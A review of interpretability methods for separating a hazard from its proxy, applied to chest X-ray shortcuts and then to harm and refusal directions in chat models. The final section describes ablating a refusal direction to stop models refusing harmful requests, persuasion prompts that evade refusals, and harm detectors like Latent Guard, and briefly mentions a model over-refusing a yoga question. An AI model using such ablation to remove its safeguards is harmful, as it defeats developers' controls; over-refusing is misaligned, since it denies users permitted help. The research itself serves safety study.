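A predictor that keeps working when its surroundings change must have learned more than the correlations in one dataset. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) worked out what an agent must learn to achieve a very demanding kind of robustness. They describe the world as a causal Bayesian network, which combines a diagram of arrows from causes to effects, like the one for wet floors, with the probability of each variable given its direct causes. An agent observes some of the variables and makes a decision, such as whether to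 give a warning. Its utility U measures how good the result is.

Let σ stand for a change in the world, π_σ for the agent's policy after that change, and π_σ* for the best possible policy. The agent's regret is at most δ if

E[U under π_σ] ≥ E[U under π_σ*] − δ.

By the theorem, if this holds for a large enough set of changes, the agent's policies contain enough information to reconstruct an approximate causal model of everything that affects the utility. The model is exact if δ is zero. For small δ, the errors in its probabilities grow in proportion to δ, and it may lack some weak causal links.

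The proof uses the points at which the best decision switches. Suppose someone floods the floor with probability q and dries it otherwise. The best decision is not to warn when q is low and to warn when q is high. The value of q at which the decision switches gives information about how likely people are to slip on each kind of floor. Richens and Everitt show that enough of these switching points, for different mixtures of changes, determine both the probabilities and the arrows.

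The theorem has several conditions:

- The agent must cope with every mixture of "local interventions" on the environment's variables, including variables it can't observe. A local intervention changes a variable by a fixed rule that ignores the other variables, such as setting it to a value or reversing it.
- The agent's decision must not affect the parts of the world that determine its utility. Classifying an X-ray meets this condition, but controlling a robot doesn't. Richens and Everitt expect that they could extend the result to such cases.
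- The best policy must depend on how the variables are distributed. Otherwise, the agent would have nothing to adapt to.
- The result holds for "almost all" environments, which excludes some with finely balanced probabilities.

The third condition limits what the theorem implies for danger predictors. If a camera could always detect whether a floor was wet, the best rule would be to warn about wet floors, whatever happened to the signs or the weather. A system could follow that rule without modelling why signs appear. If the camera detects only shine, which may come from water or wax, the best decision can depend on how often staff wax the floor. A predictor that has to adapt to changes in waxing needs more information about their causes.

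Richens and Everitt describe a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already received a treatment. To judge their risk without experimenting on them, the doctor needs to know how the treatment affects their diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms. The situation was similar for the pneumonia models, which were trained on data from a hospital that gave asthma patients intensive care but were meant to help decide whether to send those patients home.

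Ordinary danger training doesn't meet the theorem's first condition. It lowers the average loss on data from one source or a few, but it doesn't limit the regret after someone removes a sign, withholds a treatment or changes who has access to care. The theorem describes what an agent must have learned if it can adapt to all such changes, but it doesn't show that training will produce such an agent.

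The training data may not contain enough information to tell a hazard from its proxy. With enough labelled X-rays, a model can learn exactly how often each image goes with each diagnosis. But Richens and Everitt point out that these frequencies generally can't show whether the label causes the features or the features cause the label. Finding out requires further assumptions or data from a changed environment. For the asthma patients, such data would have been records of what happened to those who did not get intensive care.

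## Which probing methods can tell a hazard from a proxy?

A test set, like the training data, may not contain enough information to separate the hazard from its proxy. Every method of looking inside a network therefore works best with inputs where only one of the two is present.

### Crossing the hazard with the proxy

The basic design has four groups of inputs: those with both the hazard and the proxy, only the hazard, only the proxy, and neither. The table gives invented scores for chest X-rays, where the hazard is air around a collapsed lung and the proxy is a chest drain. The mixture's score is 0.1 when neither is present, and it rises by 0.5 for air and 0.3 for a drain.

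| Image | Hazard detector | Proxy detector | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air, drain | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Air, no drain | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| No air, drain | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| No air, no drain | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The analyst measures the effect of the air by comparing images with the same drain status. For the mixture, this effect is ((0.9 − 0.4) + (0.6 − 0.1)) / 2 = 0.5. The effect of the drain, calculated the same way, is 0.3.

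All three detectors give the same scores in the top and bottom rows. If every collapsed lung in the data has a drain and no healthy lung does, the analyst has only those two rows. The analyst can then tell only that the effects of the collapse and the drain add up to 0.8, and any split between them fits the data.

Average effects can also hide a detector's dependence on the hazard and proxy appearing together. Suppose a detector for collapsed lungs scores 0.9 when both air around the lung and a chest drain are present, and 0.1 otherwise. Air and drain each have an average effect of 0.4, which looks like an even mixture, but the detector misses every untreated collapsed lung because there is air but no drain. The analyst has to look at the scores for all four combinations of air and drain.

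In real data, some groups are small. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 19,237 X-rays from a hospital in Dunedin, New Zealand, on which experts had outlined the collapsed lungs and chest tubes.

| | Tube | No tube |
|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung | 1,253 | 1,943 |
| No collapsed lung | 170 | 15,871 |

Fewer than 1% of the images show a tube without a collapsed lung. The groups may also differ in other ways, for example if doctors leave small collapses untreated. Edited X-rays can avoid that problem to the extent that the edits are accurate.

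### What a linear probe can prove

If a linear probe separates collapsed lungs from healthy ones, the activations contain something that correlates with the diagnosis. But a flexible enough probe can also succeed by memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a control task to measure this. Their probes used activations from ELMo, an early language model, to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label from the same 45 and kept it fixed wherever the word appeared, so a probe could learn the labels only by memorising them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

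| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the large one could have got much of its accuracy from memorising. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on its second (97.2% compared with 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 compared with 31.4).

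*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that such a control task may not resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but the task always gives it the same label, so the best solution is to memorise the labels.

A more serious limitation for danger predictors is that a proxy can also produce high selectivity, which Barez and colleagues take as a sign that the representation encodes the target property. Random labels break the link with the drain as well as with the air. A probe that detected only drains would therefore be highly selective too, because it would do well on the real diagnoses and badly on random ones.

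A better control keeps the suspected proxy and randomises everything else. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which activations from a language model's step-by-step reasoning would succeed when copied into another run. Activations from early steps succeeded more often, so a probe could have scored well just by recognising the position. The control shuffled the success labels among activations from the same position, which preserved any advantage of knowing the position. All 50 main probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in one model and 0.263 in another.

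The equivalent for X-rays would be to shuffle the diagnoses among images with drains, and separately among images without. A probe trained on the shuffled labels could learn only that collapsed lungs are more common in one group. If the real probe did no better, it would have detected nothing beyond the drain. If it did better, that would show only that the activations encode the hazard, not that the model uses it to reach its verdict.

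### Removing a property to see if it matters

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether a model uses a property by removing that property from the model's activations and checking whether the output got worse. They trained a linear probe to predict the property, removed the directions the probe relied on, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated this until no probe did much better than always guessing the most common answer. They then ran the rest of the model on the edited activations.

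They applied this to BERT's last layer and measured how often the model still predicted words correctly. Before any removal, it predicted about 94% of words correctly.

| Property removed | Probe's accuracy before removal | Most common answer | Word prediction afterwards | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 kinds) | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places etc. | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
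| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

A probe could easily tell where phrases began, but removing that information did not lower BERT's accuracy. BERT encoded the information without using it at that layer, although earlier layers may have used it. When the words to be predicted were hidden, as in BERT's training, removing the same information lowered accuracy slightly, from 57.7% to 56.9%. Whether a model uses information it encodes can therefore depend on the task.

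The last column helps distinguish general damage from evidence that the model uses a property. Removing one property, the grammatical relations between words, meant removing 738 directions, and removing 738 directions at random cut accuracy to 12.3%. Across the six properties tested, the probe's accuracy was almost uncorrelated with the damage from removing them.

*LEACE* (2023) introduced a method that needs a single step and changes the activations much less. It rests on a simple fact about linear scores: a group's average score equals the score of its average activations. If images with and without drains have the same average activations, every linear score therefore has the same average in both groups. The paper proves that this condition is both necessary and sufficient. No linear predictor can do better than a constant guess, by any convex measure of error, exactly when the group means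 coincide. The edit is

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ).

Here μ is the average of all activations x. W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, P picks out the part along the difference between the group means, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. LEACE changes the activations less, measured by average squared change, than any other edit of this linear form that makes the group means equal.

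A network's later layers are usually nonlinear, so they may still recover the property. If the prediction stays the same after the edit, the network may have ignored the drain or detected it from the information that remained.

### When erasing the proxy damages the hazard

Worse predictions after erasure can also be misleading. Suppose a network has one number that is 1 when there is air around the lung and another that is 1 when there is a drain. Its readout warns whenever the first number is above 0.5, so the second doesn't affect the warning.

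In the New Zealand data, 88% of the patients with a tube had a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. The average air reading is therefore 0.88 with a tube and 0.11 without. LEACE has to make these averages equal, which it does by lowering the air reading by 0.77 in every image with a tube. (The table leaves out a small constant added to all images.)

| Image | Air reading before | Air reading after | Verdict after |
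|---|---|---|---|
| Air, tube | 1 | 0.23 | no warning |
| Air, no tube | 1 | 1 | warning |
| No air, tube | 0 | −0.77 | no warning |
| No air, no tube | 0 | 0 | no warning |

The readout now misses every treated collapsed lung. Someone running an amnesic test would wrongly conclude from the lower accuracy that the network had been using the tube.

He and colleagues prove more generally that, when the disease and the tube are associated, no edit can equalise the tube groups overall, keep a linear signal for the disease, and also equalise the tube groups within each diagnosis. They then measure the effect on the New Zealand images, using activations from RAD-DINO, a network pretrained on chest X-rays. After each edit, they train a new linear probe for collapsed lungs, whose AUROC is given in the table.

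| Comparison | No edit | LEACE | Erasure within each diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All collapsed lungs and all other images | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Treated collapsed lungs and images with neither | 0.949 | 0.614 | 0.887 |
| Untreated collapsed lungs and images with neither | 0.886 | 0.808 | 0.854 |

As in the invented example, LEACE reduced performance most on the treated cases. The last row is the clearest evidence that it also removed information about the hazard itself, because erasing tube information lowered the AUROC from 0.886 to 0.808 even though no image in that comparison contains a tube.

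LEACE also left much of the tube information in place. A linear probe tested on the data used to fit the edit got an AUROC of exactly 0.5 for tubes, as the theorem guarantees. But among new patients with the same diagnosis, the better of a linear classifier and a small neural network still detected tubes with an AUROC of 0.771, down from 0.870.

The last column of the table shows the alternative from He and colleagues, which equalises the tube groups separately among patients with and without a collapsed lung. It hid the tube about as well as LEACE did (0.767) and reduced accuracy far less. They designed it to protect privacy when hospitals share activations, but it should also make amnesic tests fairer. Because they retrained the probe after each edit, their results show what information remained, not whether an existing readout had used it.

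One of their measurements does bear on whether the model uses the tubes. Before any edit, the linear probe's score for collapsed lungs also ranked images with tubes above images without them, with an AUROC of 0.909. Ranking by diagnosis alone could reach at most 0.5 + 0.77/2, or 0.886, so the score must carry information beyond the diagnosis about the tube or something that goes with it. That is consistent with a shortcut, but also with treated collapses being larger and easier to see.

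Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) showed in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that removing a concept can make a classifier seem to rely on it when it doesn't. They trained text classifiers on examples that all had the same value of a concept, so the classifiers could not have learned to use it. They then applied the repeated removal that Elazar and colleagues used in amnesic probing. In one task, the classifier had to decide whether one sentence contradicted another, and the concept was the presence of negation words. Whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the data used for the removal, the classifier was reduced to guessing. A researcher using amnesic probing would have wrongly concluded that it relied on negation.

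Stopping the removal early didn't solve this. Kumar and colleagues used an artificial dataset where the label and the concept agreed 80% of the time. By the time accuracy first dropped, changing the concept in the text moved the classifier's probability by about 25 percentage points. That was more than before the removal began, so the procedure had created some of the dependence it was supposed to detect.

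Kumar and colleagues trace the problem with concept removal to the probe that defines the concept. Even when the concept's features perfectly separate examples with the concept from those without it, a probe can get a wider margin by also using features of the main task. Removing the probe's direction therefore removes some of those main-task features too. They recommend testing any removal method on a classifier known not to use the concept. A sound method should leave that classifier unchanged.

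They also propose a spuriousness score that requires no access to the activations. If A is a classifier's accuracy on examples where the label and the concept disagree, and A* is the accuracy of a classifier that can't use the concept, the score is

ψ = |1 − A/A*|.

With accuracies of 60% and 90%, ψ is 0.33. This is the four-group design again, applied to the verdicts.

### Concept vectors, steering and patching

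Researchers at Google introduced concept activation vectors in 2018. The analyst collects images that show a concept, such as a drain, and images that do not, and trains a linear probe to separate their activations. The vector v is the direction in which the probe's score rises fastest. If h stands for the activations and f for the rest of the network, the output's sensitivity to the concept is

∇f(h) · v,

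the rate at which the output rises as the activations move a tiny step along v. The usual summary is the share of images in a class for which this number is positive.

Unlike a probe's accuracy, this number depends on what the network does with the activations, but it can mislead if the vector mixes drains with something else. Suppose every drain example shows a collapsed lung and every comparison image shows a healthy one. In the two-number network above, v then points equally towards air and drain. A readout that uses only the air has a positive sensitivity to v in every image, so 100% of the images count as sensitive to drains. Choosing drain and comparison images with the same diagnoses would largely avoid this. The measure also covers only tiny steps along v. An output already close to 1 may hardly respond to such a step, even if removing the drain altogether would change it.

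Steering adds more of a direction to a network's activations and records how the output changes, as researchers have done with directions for harm and refusal in language models. It shows that the direction can affect the output. However, adding a large amount may take the activations outside the range that ordinary inputs produce, where the network's response is weak evidence of how it normally produces its output.

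Activation patching stays closer to ordinary inputs by copying activations from one run of the network into another. Take two X-rays of the same collapsed lung, one with a drain and one without, which the mixture scored 0.9 and 0.6. The researcher runs the network on the drained image and saves its activations at one layer and position. While the network processes the other image, the researcher replaces the activations at the same place with the saved ones and lets the network finish. If the score rises from 0.6 to 0.84, the patch has carried over

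(0.84 − 0.6) / (0.9 − 0.6) = 80%

of the drain's effect. Repeating this at other places shows where in the network the information travels.

Patching gives the most direct evidence that the network uses the drain, provided the two inputs differ only in the drain. If they also differ in the air, the patch may carry both differences, and the result is as ambiguous as the original data. A small effect doesn't prove that the network ignores the drain, because the information may pass through several places at once.

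### Inspecting and deleting features

Every method described so far needs examples in which the hazard or the proxy is present without the other. Marks and colleagues developed SHIFT in 2024 for cases where the labelled data contain no such examples. In their test, they trained a classifier to distinguish professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted profession perfectly in the training data.

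The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to express the model's activations as features, then found the features that most affected the classifier's output. A person read the text that activated each of these features and judged whether the feature was relevant to the task. After the researchers deleted the features that seemed to concern gender, the classifier relied mainly on profession, which they confirmed by testing it on biographies of men and women in both jobs. This method needs a person to supply information missing from the labels, which is easier when the proxy is gendered words than when it is something people can't recognise, such as the noise of a particular scanner.

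The method also depends on how well the features capture what the model encodes. Fomin cites a 2025 comparison by Kantamneni and colleagues across 113 tasks, in which probes on autoencoder features did worse than probes on the raw activations in 98% of settings. His own harm probes for Llama showed the same pattern on held-out datasets, with an AUROC of 0.838 using the features and 0.912 using the raw activations.

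The features can still be useful for inspection, since a somewhat less accurate probe may be easier to understand. But if they miss part of what the activations contain, deleting every feature that seems to represent a drain may leave some information about drains behind. Deleting the 14 features that Fomin had flagged for low retention across datasets barely changed his results.

### Varying how strongly a network encodes age

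In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) trained 125 versions of a network instead of editing a finished one. Each version had shared layers and two outputs, one for a disease and one for the patient's age. During training, the researchers multiplied the age output's influence on the shared layers by a chosen factor. Positive factors made these layers encode age more strongly, and negative factors made them encode it less. The researchers used 25 factors, with five training runs for each.

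To measure how strongly each network encoded age, they trained a linear predictor of age on its frozen shared layers and recorded the average error in years. The error was 6.4 years for a network trained only to predict age, and 13.6 years for always guessing the average age. They also measured how much each network's rates of correct and false alarms changed with the patient's age. If these rates vary less in networks that encode age less strongly, the encoded age is probably contributing to the variation.

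They tested this with pleural effusion, using NIH chest X-rays and two samples of them chosen to strengthen or remove the link with age.

| Training data | Age gap between patients with and without effusion | Correlation between age error and unevenness | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.1 years | −0.224 | 0.016 |
| Link strengthened | 11.2 years | −0.668 | < 0.001 |
| Link removed | about 0 | 0.116 | 0.22 |

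A negative correlation means that models that encoded less information about age had more even error rates. The test gave the strongest signal where the researchers had built in the strongest shortcut, and no significant signal where they had removed the shortcut.

How strongly a network encoded age was by itself a poor guide to how much its error rates varied with age. Among networks with an age error of 8.5 to 9.5 years, error rates changed by an average of 1.6% per decade of life in those trained on the balanced sample and 47% in those trained on the strengthened sample.

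In another test, Brown and colleagues examined a skin-disease classifier. Patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the others, and the network encoded age strongly and detected acne much less often in older patients. Yet changing how strongly it encoded age made no significant difference to this gap in detection (p = 0.07). They suggest that acne may look different in older patients or that there were too few examples. The p-value is close to the usual threshold, so some contribution from age remains possible.

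Brown and colleagues count a network's use of age as a shortcut only if it makes the network less fair without considerably improving its performance, because age is a real risk factor for many diseases. Their test shows whether such a shortcut is present but not how large its effect is, and it examines a way of training rather than one finished network. It also fails if the factor doesn't change how much age the networks encode. In principle, the same procedure could vary the encoding of chest drains and compare detection rates for treated and untreated lungs.

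### Shortcuts at different depths

Probes can also show where in a network a shortcut appears. In *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025) added three kinds of artificial shortcut to X-rays used for detecting collapsed lungs: faint noise over the whole image, a small square in a fixed place, and a square whose place varied. In the training images, the shortcut always appeared with the disease. In the test images, it was equally common with and without the disease, so the test set included all four combinations of disease and shortcut.

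The networks relied on these shortcuts. Among test images that showed a collapsed lung, the detection rate was 99 to 100 percentage points higher when the shortcut was present than when it was absent. For a network trained on clean images, the difference was 13 points with noise and 2 points with either square.

The researchers then attached linear probes for the disease to successive layers and measured each probe's confidence, defined as the average distance of its output from 0.5. Compared with the clean network, the one trained on noisy images became overconfident in the earliest layers. In the network trained on images with squares, most of the overconfidence appeared in later layers. Boland and colleagues suggest that noise consists of simple, low-level features that need little processing, while recognising a shape takes more.

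The result is convincing because the researchers already knew which networks had learned a shortcut and had a clean network for comparison. Depth alone would not have identified the shortcut, because air around a lung is also a local feature, and a network that detects the air correctly might become confident in its later layers too.

### Seventeen probes on MedCLIP

Pedersen and colleagues looked for the same patterns with real shortcuts in MedCLIP, the image-and-text model that did almost as well without chest drains as with them. They attached 17 probes to its frozen image network, one after each of the 16 blocks and one at the end, and trained each to predict a disease. On NIH images, the final probe's AUROC for collapsed lungs was 0.839 overall, 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without.

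This gap of 0.028 is much smaller than the one between the 0.94 and 0.77 that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found for an earlier network, but it doesn't show that the score ignores drains. Pedersen and colleagues divided the healthy lungs by drain status as well, so each figure compares only images with drains or only images without them, and any fixed amount that a drain adds to the score cancels out. Suppose a score starts at 0.1 and adds 0.3 for air and 0.5 for a drain. Collapsed and healthy lungs then score 0.9 and 0.6 if they have drains, and 0.4 and 0.1 if they don't. The ranking is perfect within each group, so there is no gap. Yet an untreated collapsed lung (0.4) scores lower than a healthy lung with a drain (0.6), an error that only a comparison across the two groups would reveal.

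The final probe's probabilities were also poorly calibrated. In a well-calibrated model, 80% of the images given a probability of 0.8 show the disease, but here the share with the disease was lower than the predicted probability. Calibration was slightly better for images with drains. Overconfidence can accompany a shortcut, as it did in the experiments with artificial shortcuts, but it has many other causes.

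Confidence, measured as the distance of the probe's output from 0.5 in either direction, stayed low through the first 13 blocks and then rose, to between 0.35 and 0.41 for collapsed lungs and to less than 0.25 for healthy ones. Among the healthy lungs, it was higher for those with drains. The late rise is consistent with a local shortcut, as Pedersen and colleagues suggest, but it is equally consistent with detecting the air, and they had no MedCLIP trained on clean data for comparison. The difference between healthy lungs with and without drains doesn't resolve this, because confidence doesn't show whether the drains moved the probe's output toward "collapsed" or toward "healthy". A probe trained to detect the drain itself would at least have shown where the network encodes it.

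The curves for a Spanish dataset, PadChest, were even harder to interpret. Confidence in detecting collapsed lungs rose at the third block, as it might if the model relied on scanner noise. But one of the two makes of scanner had only four collapsed lungs in the test set, and its images carried a letter "R", which would be a local shortcut.

The automatic drain labels for healthy lungs add further doubt. Pedersen and colleagues show five images that stood out in a manual check: three healthy lungs in which the label had missed a drain, a blank grey image, and an X-ray of a skull. These images weren't a random sample, so they don't give an error rate. The network that produced the labels may also have reported drains that weren't there. It found drains in 46% of the test images without a collapsed lung, whereas the experts who outlined the New Zealand images found tubes in only 1% of such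 images. The hospitals' patients may differ, but the gap is very large.

### Do several methods together do better?

In *ShortKit-ML*, Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026) combined more than 20 methods in one toolkit and compared 13 that need only a network's final activations. They left out concept activation vectors, which require examples chosen by the user. They ran 12 of the 13 on artificial activations, knowing which ones contained a shortcut. Three methods reported a shortcut every time, even when there was none. Four never reported one, because they depend on training behaviour or predictions that the artificial data lacked. Requiring at least seven methods to agree eliminated the false alarms.

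On real chest X-rays from Stanford, between six and eight of the 13 methods flagged the patient's sex, depending on the network. After excluding the three methods that always raise an alarm, the count was three to five out of ten. Agreement among methods also can't make up for a weakness they share. Cajas and colleagues define a shortcut as information about an attribute that the activations contain beyond what the diagnosis explains, so a network has a shortcut by that definition even if it never uses the information to make its prediction.

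The table compares the methods for a suspected proxy such as a drain.

| Method | What a positive result proves | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | The activations contain the drain or something that goes with it | The verdict may not use it |
| Probe with a control task | The probe did more than memorise | A probe for the disease can pass by detecting the drain, unless the control preserves it |
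| Erasure (amnesic probing, LEACE) | The verdict depends on something the edit removed | The edit may damage the hazard, or leave traces of the drain |
| Concept activation vector | The output responds to a small step along the vector | The vector may mix the drain with the disease |
| Steering | The output can respond to the direction | A strong push may create activations that never occur normally |
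| Activation patching | The copied activations carry a difference that affects the verdict | The two inputs may differ in more than the drain |
| Deleting autoencoder features | The verdict depends on the deleted features | A person may misjudge a feature, and other features may carry the same information |
| Shortcut testing | With this way of training, encoding the attribute affects how uneven the errors are | It may miss a small effect, and does not examine one finished network |
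| Confidence at each layer | Information that the probe links to the disease becomes available at that depth | The hazard can produce the same curve |

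## Does a language model represent harm separately from refusal and phrasing?

Chat models learn to refuse harmful requests, so harm and refusal usually occur together. A direction in a model's activations that separates harmful requests from harmless ones could therefore represent either the harm or the coming refusal, which is a response to the hazard, as a chest drain is a response to a collapsed lung. The direction could also represent phrasing, because harmful and harmless requests often come from datasets with different styles.

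### A single direction for refusal

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) covered 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. In each one, the researchers found a direction that largely controlled refusal. They computed it by subtracting averages:

r = (average activations for harmful requests) − (average activations for harmless requests).

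Erasing this direction stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, one model refused a request about yoga, which it described as dangerous.

This direction may represent refusal, although some readers took it for a representation of danger. It came from comparing harmful requests with harmless ones, but the models also refused the harmful requests and accepted the harmless ones, so the subtraction could not separate harm from refusal. The yoga refusal mentioned danger, but that is weak evidence, because danger is a common reason for refusing and a model that has begun to refuse may simply add it.

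### Two positions in the prompt

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, looked at cases where a model accepts a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. They recorded activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes slightly later because chat software adds a few formatting tokens after the instruction.

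At each position, the researchers located one cluster of activations for harmful requests that the model refused and another for harmless requests that it accepted. They then measured which cluster was closer to the activations for each request the model got wrong, either a harmful one it accepted or a harmless one it refused.

| Mistake | Closer cluster at the end of the instruction | Closer cluster at the end of the prompt |
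|---|---|---|
| Harmless request, refused | Harmless, accepted | Harmful, refused |
| Harmful request, accepted | Harmful, refused | Harmless, accepted |

At the end of the instruction, the mistakes tended to group with requests that were equally harmful or harmless, but at the end of the prompt, with requests that got the same response. This comparison uses the same four-group design as before, with refusal in place of the drain.

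Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a model may refuse a harmless request because it has misjudged the request as harmful, and that the later activations could reflect this misjudgement. The pattern therefore doesn't prove that the later position encodes refusal.

To test this, they computed a harm direction at the end of the instruction, running from the centre of the harmless cluster to the centre of the harmful one, and compared it with a refusal direction computed at the end of the prompt. In Llama 2, the two directions were nearly at right angles, with a cosine similarity of only about 0.1. Yet adding either one to harmless requests made Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 refuse them. Distinguishing the directions by their effects therefore required a task in which harm and refusal would lead to different answers.

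### Asking whether a request could cause harm

To separate recognising harm from refusing, Zhao and colleagues changed what the model had to answer. They described the user's request, asked whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. Recognising harm then leads to an affirmative word, while refusals usually begin with a negative one. The table gives their examples.

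| Request | Answer without steering | Harm direction | Refusal direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | No | Added: Certainly | No |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | Subtracted: No | No |

When the refusal direction was added to the cake request, the models generally kept answering "No". When it was added to the bomb request, their answer changed from "Certainly" to "No". If the direction represented harm, both answers should have been "Certainly".

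Adding the harm direction to an ordinary harmless request makes the model refuse, so the direction also can't just be a push towards agreement. Together, the two results are good evidence that the direction affects something the model uses both to answer questions about harm and to decide whether to refuse.

In a LessWrong forum discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a reader objected that answering "No" to a question is not the same as declining to answer it. A co-author agreed that the refusal direction may produce words associated with refusal rather than a decision to decline. The co-author expected the model to give a mixture of refusals and negative answers if it were not instructed to answer "Certainly" or "No". The objection weakens the interpretation of the refusal direction more than the interpretation of the harm direction.

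The question test doesn't rule out that the direction represents alarming wording rather than harm, because a direction for wording could also make a model refuse an ordinary request and answer "Certainly" when asked about harm. The clustering is some evidence against this explanation. Harmless requests that a model refuses often contain alarming words, as XSTest's do, yet they still grouped with other harmless requests at the end of the instruction. But the experiments did not vary the wording independently of the harm.

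### Different kinds of harm

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* also found that the harm direction varied across risk categories, while the refusal direction was more consistent. We would expect this if a model has several representations of harm that lead to a common response. *Harmfulness directions in OLMo* likewise found that the directions for different kinds of harm did not converge on a single one.

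The directions for fraud and weapons could differ because requests about them use different words, even if the model represents harm the same way in both. *Death by a Thousand Directions* (2025) gives some reason to suspect this. Its separate probes for subcategories of harm in Llama 3.1 8B averaged about 0.90 accuracy on familiar data but only 0.60 to 0.65 on new data.

### The harm direction as a detector

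Zhao and colleagues used their finding to build a detector called Latent Guard, which classifies a request by the cluster its activations fall into. With Qwen2, it correctly classified 75% of harmful requests that used persuasion to avoid a refusal, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3. The harm signal also changed little after further training taught the models to accept harmful requests.

Latent Guard's advantage over Llama Guard doesn't extend to every kind of request. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) tested both detectors on direct harmful requests mixed with ordinary instructions and the harmless questions from XSTest. Latent Guard's AUROC was 0.959 and Llama Guard's was 0.994. With false alarms limited to 1% of harmless prompts, Latent Guard caught 57.6% of the harmful ones and Llama Guard caught 93.2%.

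Later detectors of this kind may do better. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* describes one that tracks a prompt's position along the harm direction from layer to layer and reports F1 scores 2.3 to 4.1 points higher than those of earlier activation-based detectors.

### Why right angles prove little

Directions with low cosine similarity can control the same behavior, so the low similarity between harm and refusal does not by itself show that they are separate concepts. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found several directions that all controlled refusal, even though they were at right angles to one another (a cosine similarity of zero). They searched for these directions by gradient descent, instead of subtracting average activations, in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. Adding more of a direction had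 to make refusal more likely, and removing it had to stop refusals of harmful requests while leaving responses to harmless ones largely unchanged.

In every model they tested, they found whole regions of such directions, in up to five dimensions. If b₁ to b_N are directions at right angles, the region is a cone containing every combination

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with no λ below zero and at least one above it.

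Directions at right angles are not necessarily independent either. Let r and v be two such directions of length 1, and x the activations. Removing v from x leaves the part along r unchanged:

r · (x − v(v · x)) = r · x − (r · v)(v · x) = r · x,

because r · v = 0. This holds only at the layer where the edit takes place. Later layers are nonlinear and can mix the two directions, and removing one did in fact weaken the other further on.

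Wollschläger and colleagues therefore proposed a stricter criterion, under which removing either direction must not change how strongly the other appears at any layer. They still found several refusal directions that approximately met it. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of these directions together had a larger effect, which suggests that they contribute in different ways. However, the researchers trained all the directions to produce the same target responses, which they note may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms. *Refusal Is Complicated As Hell* reports two perpendicular refusal directions linked to two categories of harm, but similarly cautions that geometry alone doesn't prove they have different causes.

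The angle between two directions also depends on where in the prompt the activations are taken. Llorente-Saguer computed two directions from harmful and harmless prompts at the same layer, one from the last token and the other from the highest value of each activation across the prompt. Both directions separated harmful from harmless prompts very well, but they were on average 73° apart (a cosine similarity of about 0.3). Zhao and colleagues took their two directions from different tokens, so part of the angle they found may come from that difference. Their question test is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on the angle.

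### Harm without refusal in 2026 models

A direct way to separate harm from refusal is to look for a representation of harm in models that don't refuse. Llorente-Saguer studied 12 small models from four families, each in three versions: one before chat training, one after it, and one from which other developers had removed the refusal direction. A direction fitted to 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts distinguished harmful from harmless prompts with an average AUROC of 0.982. Removing the refusal direction changed the AUROC by at most 0.003, and within each family the three versions' AUROCs differed by at most 0.013.

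The probes are therefore unlikely to depend on whether the model is about to refuse. The models without chat training are especially useful evidence for this, because removing one refusal direction may leave others in place, as the results of Wollschläger and colleagues imply. These experiments show that the models encode something that accompanies harm, but not that they use it.

*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found a similar separation in a multilingual model. The change in activations that accompanied refusal was nearly orthogonal to the harm direction at every layer (cosine similarity of at most 0.10). The model detected harm in its middle layers, while the refusal change was small in the early layers and about 37 times as large by layer 18. Adding the harm direction at layer 10 in a single pass had no lasting effect on the output, whereas Zhao and colleagues produced refusals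 by adding theirs. *HARC* (2026) also reports separable directions for harm and refusal in five model families.

The closest replication of the question test, in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026), gave mixed results. Steering reversed 33% of the answers in Qwen. In Llama, the original result did not hold up in a comparison with random directions, a control for the general disruption that steering can cause.

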